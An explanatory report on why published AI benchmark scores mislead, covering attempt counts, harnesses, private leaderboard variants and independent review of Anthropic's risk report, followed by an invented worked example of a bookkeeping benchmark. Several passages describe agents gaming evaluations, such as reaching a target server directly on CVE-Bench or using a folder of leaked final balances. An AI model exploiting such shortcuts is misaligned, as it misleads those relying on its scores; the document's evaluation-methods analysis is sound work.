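The number of attempts can matter more than any of this. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. OpenAI gave both figures for both models, so readers can see that Astra leads by about 32 points with one attempt and 31 with four. If OpenAI had compared Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's one-attempt score, it could have reported a 43-point lead using accurate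 scores.

The effect becomes very large with enough attempts. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI pooled 127 runs by various models and found that at least one run had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. That is a useful estimate of what is within reach, but a user benefits only if they can tell which of the 127 answers is right.

### Scores that changed on launch day

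Several numbers in OpenAI's Astra announcement changed within hours of publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Claude Fable 5.1's listed score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%. OpenAI later restored the 87.8% figure.

These swings amount to at most four problems. Epoch AI keeps 41 problems of that tier private, and the percentages match 36, 32 and 34 problems solved, against Astra's 40. On a set that small, a score near 85% has a standard error of almost 6 points. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the version, harness and run, which is a reasonable explanation here. But readers who saw the page when it showed the lowest score would have thought that Astra led by 20 points instead of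 10.

Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test is harder to judge. It went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation doesn't give the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether the drop to 2% came from a few answers changing or from a different way of running the test.

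### Where do the rivals' scores come from?

Forlini reports that developers usually take scores for other companies' models from published leaderboards. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined how common this copying is in 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Türkoğlu sampled the 40 at random, stratified by year, from 64 eligible reports.

| What the report did | Reports out of 40 |
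|---|---|
| Reran the models it compared, under one setup | 8 |
| Copied some or all comparison scores from other reports | 22 |
| Included any evaluation by a third party | 8 |

Two language models read every report, and a third settled their disagreements. A program checked that their quotations were genuine, but no person has yet checked how the models coded the reports. The first two models agreed fairly well on these items (0.73 to 0.88 after allowing for chance), so the counts are probably about right. The counts don't cover closed models, whose developers may behave differently.

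Türkoğlu recommends that developers rerun their rivals' models and label any score they copy. Rerunning is better for comparing models under identical conditions, but a developer has little reason to spend a week finding the best settings for a competitor. A copied score at least reflects the rival's own best effort. A developer that reruns a rival's model and gets a lower score than the rival published should therefore print both. This takes no extra testing, and readers who see a large gap would know that the harness may not suit the rival's model.

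### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI said that its model o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark OpenAI had funded. When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, it got about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). At least four things had changed between the two tests, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that OpenAI exaggerated.

The best-documented change is to the model. Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which tested the December version on its own puzzles, as saying that the public o3 "is a different model" tuned for chat and products. All the released versions also used less computing power than the one the foundation tested. An OpenAI employee confirmed that the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that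 the released model also did significantly worse than the preview on ARC Prize's tests, so the drop wasn't limited to FrontierMath.

The problems had changed as well. Epoch AI explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI may have used 180 problems from an early version, while Epoch used 290 from a later one. This can't fully explain the difference in scores if the larger set contained the smaller one. A model that solved 25% of the 180 problems solved 45, so it would score about 15.5% on the 290 even if it failed every added problem.

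The other two changes are the harness and the computing budget. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or allowed more computing. OpenAI's Mark Chen had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute" settings, meaning that the model did a lot of computing before it answered. OpenAI had also published a lower figure that roughly matched Epoch's later result. Epoch's budget may have been too tight. In November 2025 it raised its limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly running out of tokens.

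OpenAI's 25% was a true result, but it was for a model that nobody could buy, on a budget that few customers would pay for, and most people heard only the headline figure. Epoch couldn't work out how much each change contributed because OpenAI had run its tests alone. After a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini, Epoch wrote, "We lack full insight into their methods" (quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*).

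The benchmark itself also contained errors, which affected both parties' scores. In June 2026, Epoch released an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so neither 25% nor 10% was an exact measure of o3's mathematical ability.

### Twenty-seven versions of one model

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, uses prompts from its visitors instead of a fixed set of questions. Each visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into ratings, much as chess organisations rate players from their games.

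Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few developers could test many versions privately and publish only the rating of the one they preferred. They counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic groups.

Choosing the best of several ratings inflates the result, because the winner is partly better and partly lucky. Suppose that the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and that random variation in the votes adds an error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If both follow a normal distribution, the highest of $N$ ratings exceeds the average version's true rating by

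$$c_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,, \quad\text{of which}\quad \frac{c_N\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}\ \text{ is luck.}$$

For 27 versions, $c_N$ is about 2.0. Singh and colleagues report margins of roughly ±21 points on their own ratings, which makes $\sigma$ about 11 if these are 95% intervals. Picking the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies of one model would then add about 22 points from luck alone. If the versions' true ratings varied as much as the noise, the total gain would be 31 points, about half of it genuine. The gain is mostly luck when the versions are nearly identical and mostly genuine when they are very different, as in ordinary product development. Scoring the chosen version on fresh votes would remove the lucky part in either case.

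Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to the live leaderboard twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. These are only two pairs, and chance could easily produce the first gap, but a developer who reported only the higher score would still benefit from it. The paper's simulations suggest bigger gains, but its figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another.

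Private testing also helps developers because each version collects visitors' prompts. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data that was 70% from the Arena, its win rate on a test that closely tracks the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the site showed its model to visitors less often than other models. That gives them an interest in the conclusion, though the 27 versions of a competitor's model would have been hard to make up.

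Meta faced a more serious accusation over Llama 4, that the published scores came from a different version than the one it released. According to Forlini, Meta denied boosting its scores in this way, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. This would be worse than a lucky choice, which overstates a real product's performance, because a buyer may learn nothing about the product from a different version's scores.

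### The adapter behind 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which built it, scores models on how few actions they need compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the benchmark in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in a "Provider Adapter". In the standard harness, the model decides what to write in its notes and carries only those notes forward. The adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models to keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the history when it gets too long. The adapter's runs were also about 3.7 times faster.

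The adapter behind the higher score doesn't solve any puzzles. It lets the model refer back to its earlier reasoning, as the human players could. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore overstates the case against that score in its title. ARC Prize measured both scores itself and published them together, so neither is an error. The 99.9% score is the relevant one for a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's memory features, and 62.7% is the relevant one for someone who wants to compare companies' models through one plain interface.

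It is fairer to criticize OpenAI's table of results, which puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% comes from the generic harness, and OpenAI knew how much that harness had held Sol back, because five weeks earlier it had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same two features. The table shows a lead of 92 points, while the lead in ARC Prize's own harness is 55. That is still an enormous improvement, and a table with matching conditions would have shown it.

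The extra 1.3 points between the draft and final announcements have a similar origin. Forlini reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6%, which is ARC Prize's result at maximum reasoning effort. The final figure, 99.9%, is ARC Prize's result at the lower "high" setting. OpenAI states in a footnote that it reports the maximum score at any effort level. The choice of setting hardly matters here, since the scores at all six settings were between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter. It would have mattered much more in the standard harness, where the six scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

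People noticed the gaps for o3 and Astra because they were so large, so we can't infer from them how much developers' scores usually exceed independent ones. To find out, outside evaluators would have to test many released models on the same tasks their developers used. Running the tests with the developer's exact settings would expose mistakes and lucky runs. Repeating them with the evaluator's own settings would then show how much of each score depends on elicitation. Only 8 of Türkoğlu's 40 reports include any third-party test, so little data exists for such a comparison.

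### Why an outside score can be too low

Developers can reasonably reply that outsiders often test their models badly. OpenAI investigated Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 because it was puzzled that a model that had helped solve open problems in mathematics and had beaten a Pokémon game could barely play the benchmark's simple games. It found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too. OpenAI had trained Sol to rely on its earlier reasoning, which is normally available when customers use the model. With both problems fixed, Sol also needed only a sixth as many output tokens.

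Ordinary technical trouble can have the same effect. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, errors on the network or xAI's servers interrupted 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally counted those as failures. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. Solving all eight interrupted problems as well would have raised its score to 19%, though that is very unlikely. Engineers at xAI could have run the eight problems again.

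Developers also have models that nobody else can test yet, and they can pay for more runs. Running the twelve combinations of harness and reasoning effort in ARC Prize's results for Astra cost about $359,000 in total. Developers sometimes report problems with benchmarks on which their own models score well. OpenAI published its audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro even though it had recommended both benchmarks and reported high scores on them.

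Developers' expertise is a strong reason to let them choose the settings for their own models, but it doesn't justify letting them also run the test, choose which results to publish and decide how to treat their competitors. An outside evaluator can use the developer's settings, as ARC Prize did with the adapter, and report the result beside one from a common harness.

### An evaluator inside Anthropic

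A developer can also benefit from a number that looks low. Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for when AI greatly speeds up AI research, and crossing it brings scrutiny. In its August 2026 public risk report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR read the private version of that report, and Brinsa (2026) describes its contents in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers the impression of a comfortable margin that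 Anthropic's own figures didn't support. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

The review was part of a much larger project. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

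METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because other companies may tune their models more to benchmarks. It couldn't determine which explanation was right, even with eleven weeks of access.

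Readers outside the company can check very little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

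That right to disclose is valuable because readers at least know what is missing. But the public has to trust METR's judgement on the central question, and METR relied largely on Anthropic's records. An arrangement like this can catch a company that summarises its data too favourably, as it did in August, but would be much less likely to catch one that falsified the data or never showed evaluators the worst of it.

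METR needs developers' cooperation to do this kind of work, which could make it reluctant to criticise them. Its record is reassuring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards.

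### Remedies, and what the law requires

The law requires little of this. The EU's AI Act, as adopted, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods and to document adversarial tests. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and to state how far third parties were involved. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risk. Both laws are about danger, and neither specifies a harness, a budget or a number of attempts for the programming and mathematics scores in a launch announcement. General rules against deceptive advertising still apply, but they would be hard to use against a developer that publishes a true score with an accurate footnote.

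Better practice therefore depends mostly on benchmark builders and on the developers themselves. The main proposals address different problems.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret tasks run by an outsider | Training on the test | Private tests of many versions, with only the best published |
| Published transcripts | Hidden settings, unnoticed cheating, grading mistakes | Cannot cover secret tasks without revealing them |
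| A fixed budget for every model | Extra computing for the developer's own model | Scores that are too low for models that need more |
| Advance registration | Dropping bad results, changing settings afterwards | Unregistered trial runs on public tasks |
| Rules on funding | Payment that depends on the result | The evaluator's need for future access |

Several of these exist already. ARC Prize recognises a score as verified only if it comes from a hidden test set, and an academic panel validates its method. It also has a separate set of public tasks, for which it publishes the models' outputs and the cost and score on each task, so it can share transcripts without revealing the hidden test. When xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4, Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and committed to publishing the results whatever they were. This commitment mattered because Grok 4 scored only 2% on the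 hardest tier.

Fixed budgets are the most overrated of these remedies, because a limit that suits one generation of models can be too low to be fair to the next. Epoch had to raise its own limit tenfold for this reason. Reporting each model's score at several budgets would be more informative. Buyers could then look at the scores for the budget they can afford, and developers could still show what their models do with a large one.

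Advance registration would have helped most in the cases above, but it is the least developed remedy. Before testing, a developer would tell the benchmark's operator the model version, harness, budget and number of attempts, and the operator would publish every registered result. Singh and colleagues propose something close to this for Chatbot Arena. They would ban developers from withdrawing scores and set a public limit on how many private versions each developer can test, for example three at a time. In the formula above, reducing the number of identical copies from 27 to 3 cuts $c_N$ from 2.0 to 0.85 and the gain from luck from 22 points to about 9. Publishing all three ratings would let readers correct for the remaining gain.

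Registration can't work where the developer runs the test on its own computers, because nobody else would see the attempts it chose not to register. For those scores, it would be easier, and still helpful, for companies to explain what changed in a test whenever they revise a published score, as Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini they should. If OpenAI had added one line of explanation on launch day, readers would have known why Claude Fable 5.1's score had dropped by four problems in an afternoon.

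## How would one build a benchmark whose score can be trusted?

Suppose a bookkeeping firm with 2,000 small-business clients builds a benchmark called MonthEnd to measure how often an accountant would accept the monthly books an AI agent prepares. This example and its numbers are invented, but real benchmarks have had problems with most of the steps in building one.

Three published checklists cover much of what it takes to build a trustworthy benchmark. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, ranging from how the ability is defined to how the code is maintained. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* later introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, for tests in which an AI system carries out a task. Bean and colleagues based their checklist on their review of 445 papers.

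### The claim and the months to test

The firm starts by writing the claim it wants to make: "When this agent does a month's books for one of our clients on a budget of $10, a qualified accountant will accept them without correction X% of the time." Salaudeen and colleagues would call this a claim about a criterion, because anyone can observe acceptance directly. The firm therefore needn't settle whether the agent understands accounting. Bean and colleagues advise builders to state what a benchmark excludes, so the firm states that MonthEnd excludes payroll, tax returns and foreign currency.

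The firm could instead measure what mistakes cost. *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) does this in a benchmark about auditing Brazilian companies. A missed defect costs the expected fine or tax, and a false alarm costs R$250 of professional time. Combining AI with fixed accounting rules was slightly cheaper on average than using the rules alone, but the difference could be due to chance and would disappear if a false alarm cost more than about R$581. The invented firm keeps acceptance as its measure, because that is the decision its accountants make, but it also records how long each rejected month takes to correct.

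The population is the 24,000 client-months the firm closed in the past year. The firm draws 220 clients at random and takes one month from each. Only 17.1% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes a benchmark based on a year of one real company's books. Those books are realistic, but one company can't represent the firm's 2,000 clients.

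*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is the closest real benchmark to MonthEnd, with month-end tasks for invented companies. It was designed to separate models, but leading models scored too high on the original 599 tasks, so the builders kept only 160, from the ten companies that were hardest for models. This is sensible for ranking models, but a score on deliberately hard tasks can't forecast performance in an ordinary month, so MonthEnd doesn't filter for difficulty.

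Benchek and colleagues also removed 24 tasks in which the agent should have refused or asked for missing information. Real clients often lose receipts, so MonthEnd keeps months with missing information and uses a language model to answer the agent's questions as the client would. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an experiment in which the choice of simulated user changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. The firm therefore gives its simulated client the real client's emails and uses the same simulator in every test.

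Real books also include judgements that synthetic ones often lack. *FinBalance* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic accounting records, doesn't fully cover judgements about materiality (whether an error is big enough to matter) or industry-specific policies. But the firm has to change names and amounts in real books to protect its clients, and these edits can leave clues. In an early version of Theodoro and Theodoro's benchmark, the set of scanned documents in a company's files could hint at whether the books contained a defect. When the scans were noisy, an agent that looked at them beat simple text-recognition software by R$5,084 per company. After Theodoro and Theodoro removed the clue, the agent was R$888 behind, which could be chance, and they retracted the general claim.

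### Graders that agree with accountants

A program checks that the bank balances reconcile and that no transaction is missing. An LLM judge uses a rubric to grade the rest, such as whether an expense is in the right category. A month passes only if it meets every essential criterion, because an accountant has to accept or reject the whole month. Partial credit would give a much higher score. In *APEX-Accounting*, Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria but fully passed only 9.5% of the tasks on a single attempt.

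The firm tests its graders on 100 months of books that accountants have accepted and 100 that they have rejected. These include work by several agents, and otherwise correct books in which the firm has planted one error. The graders pass 92 of the accepted months and 12 of the rejected ones.

Testing verdicts on whole months matters because small errors add up. Benchek and colleagues' judge agreed with the majority view of three experts on 97.1% of 1,687 criteria, and it recognised 97.4% of the criteria that an answer had met. If its errors were independent, it would pass a perfect answer on all 14 criteria of a typical task only $0.974^{14}$, or about 70%, of the time. Errors probably cluster on ambiguous criteria, which would make the problem smaller, but nobody can tell by how much from the 97.1% alone.

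A grader that is equally strict with every agent does little harm, because the firm will later compare its scores with real acceptance. Errors that differ between agents are much worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality as $J = 1-g-f$, where $g$ is the share of good work it rejects and $f$ is the share of bad work it accepts. A perfect judge has a $J$ of 1, and one that guesses has a $J$ of 0. On biology questions, one judge's $J$ was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, correcting two models' scores with the same error rates gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

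Benchek and colleagues' judge was far better, but its accuracy varied by model. When it marked a criterion as met, it was wrong about 8% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The invented firm therefore reports the judge's error rates separately for each agent. Those rates are rough because 200 months are divided among several agents, so any corrected score needs an interval that includes this uncertainty, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends.

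### People, a pilot and a secret set

Bookkeepers who don't know the clients redo 40 of the months from scratch. They take a median of three hours, and 33 of their 40 attempts pass. Benchek and colleagues had independent experts redo 20 tasks, and the expert's answer differed from the official one on one task. The firm investigates every such disagreement, since either answer may be wrong. Staff who already know a client work faster, so the firm also records how long the original bookkeepers took.

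Reuel and colleagues include human performance among their criteria, but only 32.4% of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with people. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports how its benchmark meets the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and names the lack of a human baseline as the main gap.

The pilot uses 20 months and three agents. The firm also runs its existing rule-based software and an agent that does nothing. The software is worth including because ordinary automation can be hard to beat. In one of Theodoro and Theodoro's studies, a strong set of fixed rules left errors worth R$108 per company on clean scans, compared with R$5,699 for the best agent.

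The Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends investigating surprising pilot results. Its developers did this on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where agents kept succeeding at one kind of attack. The agents could reach the target server directly, and removing that access lowered their success rate by 10%. In MonthEnd's pilot, staff notice that agents pass some difficult months suspiciously quickly, and find a folder that still contains the accountant's final balances.

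The firm also stores a copy of everything the agent needs, because live services change. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section.

The firm publishes the 20 pilot months as examples and keeps the other 200 secret. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering projects, shows how misleading visible test cases can be. Three leading models averaged 64 on the cases they could see while working and 48 on the hidden ones. The agents also forecast their hidden scores, but their 80% intervals contained the true score in only 55% of runs.

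### Settling the rules before the test

MonthEnd uses the harness and the $10 budget that the firm would use at work, and each agent gets one attempt per month. The budget can change which model scores highest. With $1 per task, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8% on *APEX-Accounting* and Muse Spark 1.1 scored 47.2%. With $50, Claude led 55% to 52%. A different harness changed scores by only 1.2 points on average, but Grok 4.5 gained 7.5 points, so the firm's choice of harness may still matter.

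Before the first full test, the firm publishes its plan. The score will be the share of the 200 months that an agent passes. If an outage stops a run, the firm will repeat it, but an agent that runs out of money or submits nothing fails. The plan also specifies the statistical method, which the firm must choose before it sees the scores. CAISI has tested statistical models that often estimate uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

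A plan like this is useful only if the firm follows it when the results are inconvenient. For their third study, Theodoro and Theodoro had registered a check on their automatic scorer. The check failed, so they labelled every result from that study exploratory.

### Where the checklists stop

According to all three checklists, builders should define what they are measuring, check automatic grading, guard against leaked answers and report uncertainty. Many have not done so. Reuel and colleagues found that 14 of the 24 benchmarks they assessed reported neither repeated runs nor any estimate of uncertainty. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist's developers examined ten popular benchmarks and found faults in the tasks of seven, the grading of seven, and the reporting of all ten.

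The checklists differ mainly in emphasis. Bean and colleagues say the most about sampling and about whether a task represents the ability it is meant to test. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is the most useful for finding shortcuts and grading faults, and Reuel and colleagues cover documentation and maintenance best.

None of the three requires builders to measure an outcome outside the benchmark. Bean and colleagues ask builders to justify a benchmark's relevance to real applications, which they can do with a good argument and no new data. Reuel and colleagues describe their checklist as a minimum standard that can't establish whether a benchmark suits a particular use.

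Official guidance has similar limits. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network, doesn't cover how to build or interpret an evaluation. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is more relevant because it introduces a draft framework for assessing AI systems' real-world outcomes.

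There is also little evidence that following a checklist improves prediction. The best result comes from CVE-Bench, where the Agentic Benchmark Checklist helped reduce an overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. The new score measured success on the benchmark's own tasks more accurately, but nobody compared it with success in real attacks. Fixing a broken grader should usually help prediction too, though a perfectly graded benchmark can still have the wrong tasks. As Salaudeen and colleagues point out, no checklist can settle every question of validity.

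### From a 70% score to a forecast

The firm therefore collects the missing evidence itself. It gives eight agents that have completed MonthEnd 40 new client-months each, all from different clients. Accountants review the 320 results together with 80 months done by the firm's own bookkeepers, without knowing who did which. Each review takes an hour and costs $50, so the 400 reviews cost $20,000. The accountants accept 68 of the bookkeepers' 80 months, or 85%.

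| Agent | MonthEnd score | Real months accepted, out of 40 | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 9 | 22.5% |
| B | 45% | 6 | 15% |
| C | 55% | 16 | 40% |
| D | 60% | 10 | 25% |
| E | 60% | 20 | 50% |
| F | 65% | 18 | 45% |
| G | 75% | 18 | 45% |
| H | 80% | 23 | 57.5% |

The average score is 60%, but the average acceptance rate is only 37.5%. A straight line fitted by least squares gives the expected acceptance rate $\hat{a}$ for an agent with score $s$, both in per cent:

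$$\hat{a} = 37.5 + 0.90\,(s-60)$$

For a new agent that scores 70%, the forecast is 37.5 + 9, or about 47%. The real rates scatter around the line with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 9.1 points, so the forecast needs an interval:

$$\hat{a} \pm t\,\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{8}+\frac{(s-60)^2}{1300}}$$

The 1 under the root accounts for the new agent's distance from the line. The other two terms account for uncertainty in the line's height and slope. The 1,300 is the sum of the squared differences between the eight scores and their average. With eight agents, $t$ is 1.44 for an 80% interval. The margin is 1.44 × 9.1 × 1.10, or about 14 points, so the firm should expect its accountants to accept between 32% and 61% of the agent's next 40 months. A 95% interval would run from 22% to 71%.

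The firm can check this method by leaving out one agent at a time and predicting its acceptance rate from the other seven. Six of the eight rates fall inside their 80% intervals, which is about as many as expected. The other two rates belong to agents D and E, which have the same score but very different acceptance rates.

Luck in which 40 months each agent received would alone produce about 7.3 points of scatter. Removing it from the total of 9.1 leaves $\sqrt{9.1^2-7.3^2}$, or about 5.4 points, from real differences that MonthEnd doesn't detect. Reviewing 200 months per agent would reduce the total scatter to about 6.4 points, but adding more months wouldn't reduce it below about 5.4.

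The interval from 32% to 61% is wide, but the firm would get almost the same margin if it skipped the benchmark and tried the new agent on 40 real months. A firm that wants to assess only one agent should run that trial instead. MonthEnd becomes worthwhile when new agents appear every few weeks, because after the first eight agents the firm can get a forecast of similar precision without using more of its accountants' time.

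*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging benchmarks by how well their rankings predict rankings on new data, and acknowledges that parts of the proposal are untested. MonthEnd would do well on this measure, since the rank correlation between its scores and acceptance rates is about 0.83. But a firm that wants to know how much work it can delegate, as well as which agent is best, also needs the fitted line.

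### When to measure the relation again

The line is valid only for the tasks, graders, harness and budget that produced it, so the firm has to repeat the reviews if it changes any of them substantially. It should also repeat them if its clients or its accountants' standards change.

The line is also unreliable outside the range of scores used to fit it. For an agent that scores 95%, the formula gives a forecast of 69% with an 80% margin of 19 points. Even that margin holds only if the relation stays linear above 80%, where the firm has no data.

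New training methods are harder to notice. Suppose a developer trains an agent on thousands of tasks resembling MonthEnd's published examples, and its score rises from 60% to 80% while its real work stays the same. The forecast would wrongly rise by 18 points. The firm should review 40 real months from at least one new agent every quarter, and more often when scores jump. For an agent that scored 70%, fewer than 9 or more than 28 acceptances would fall outside the 95% interval and justify measuring the relation again. One check could easily miss a smaller drift, so the firm also adds each quarter's results to its records and looks for a run of forecast errors in the same direction.

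### Wording the result

Reuel and colleagues ask builders to explain how people should and shouldn't interpret a score. The firm's report on the new agent, Agent K, could read:

> In November 2026, the firm tested Agent K once on each of MonthEnd's 200 secret client-months, using the firm's own harness and a limit of $10 per client-month. The agent passed 140, or 70% (95% interval 64% to 76%). Bookkeepers who didn't know the clients passed 33 of the 40 client-months they attempted. Based on reviews of eight earlier agents, the firm expects its accountants to accept about 47% of Agent K's books without correction (80% interval 32% to 61% for the next 40 client-months). The accountants accepted 85% of the books prepared by the firm's own staff. The firm chose the scoring rule and forecasting method before the test and has no financial interest in any of the agents. The results apply to the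 firm's small-business clients and exclude payroll, tax returns and foreign currency. They do not show which months the agent will get wrong, what its mistakes will cost, how much staff time it will save, or how it would perform for another firm or on a different budget.
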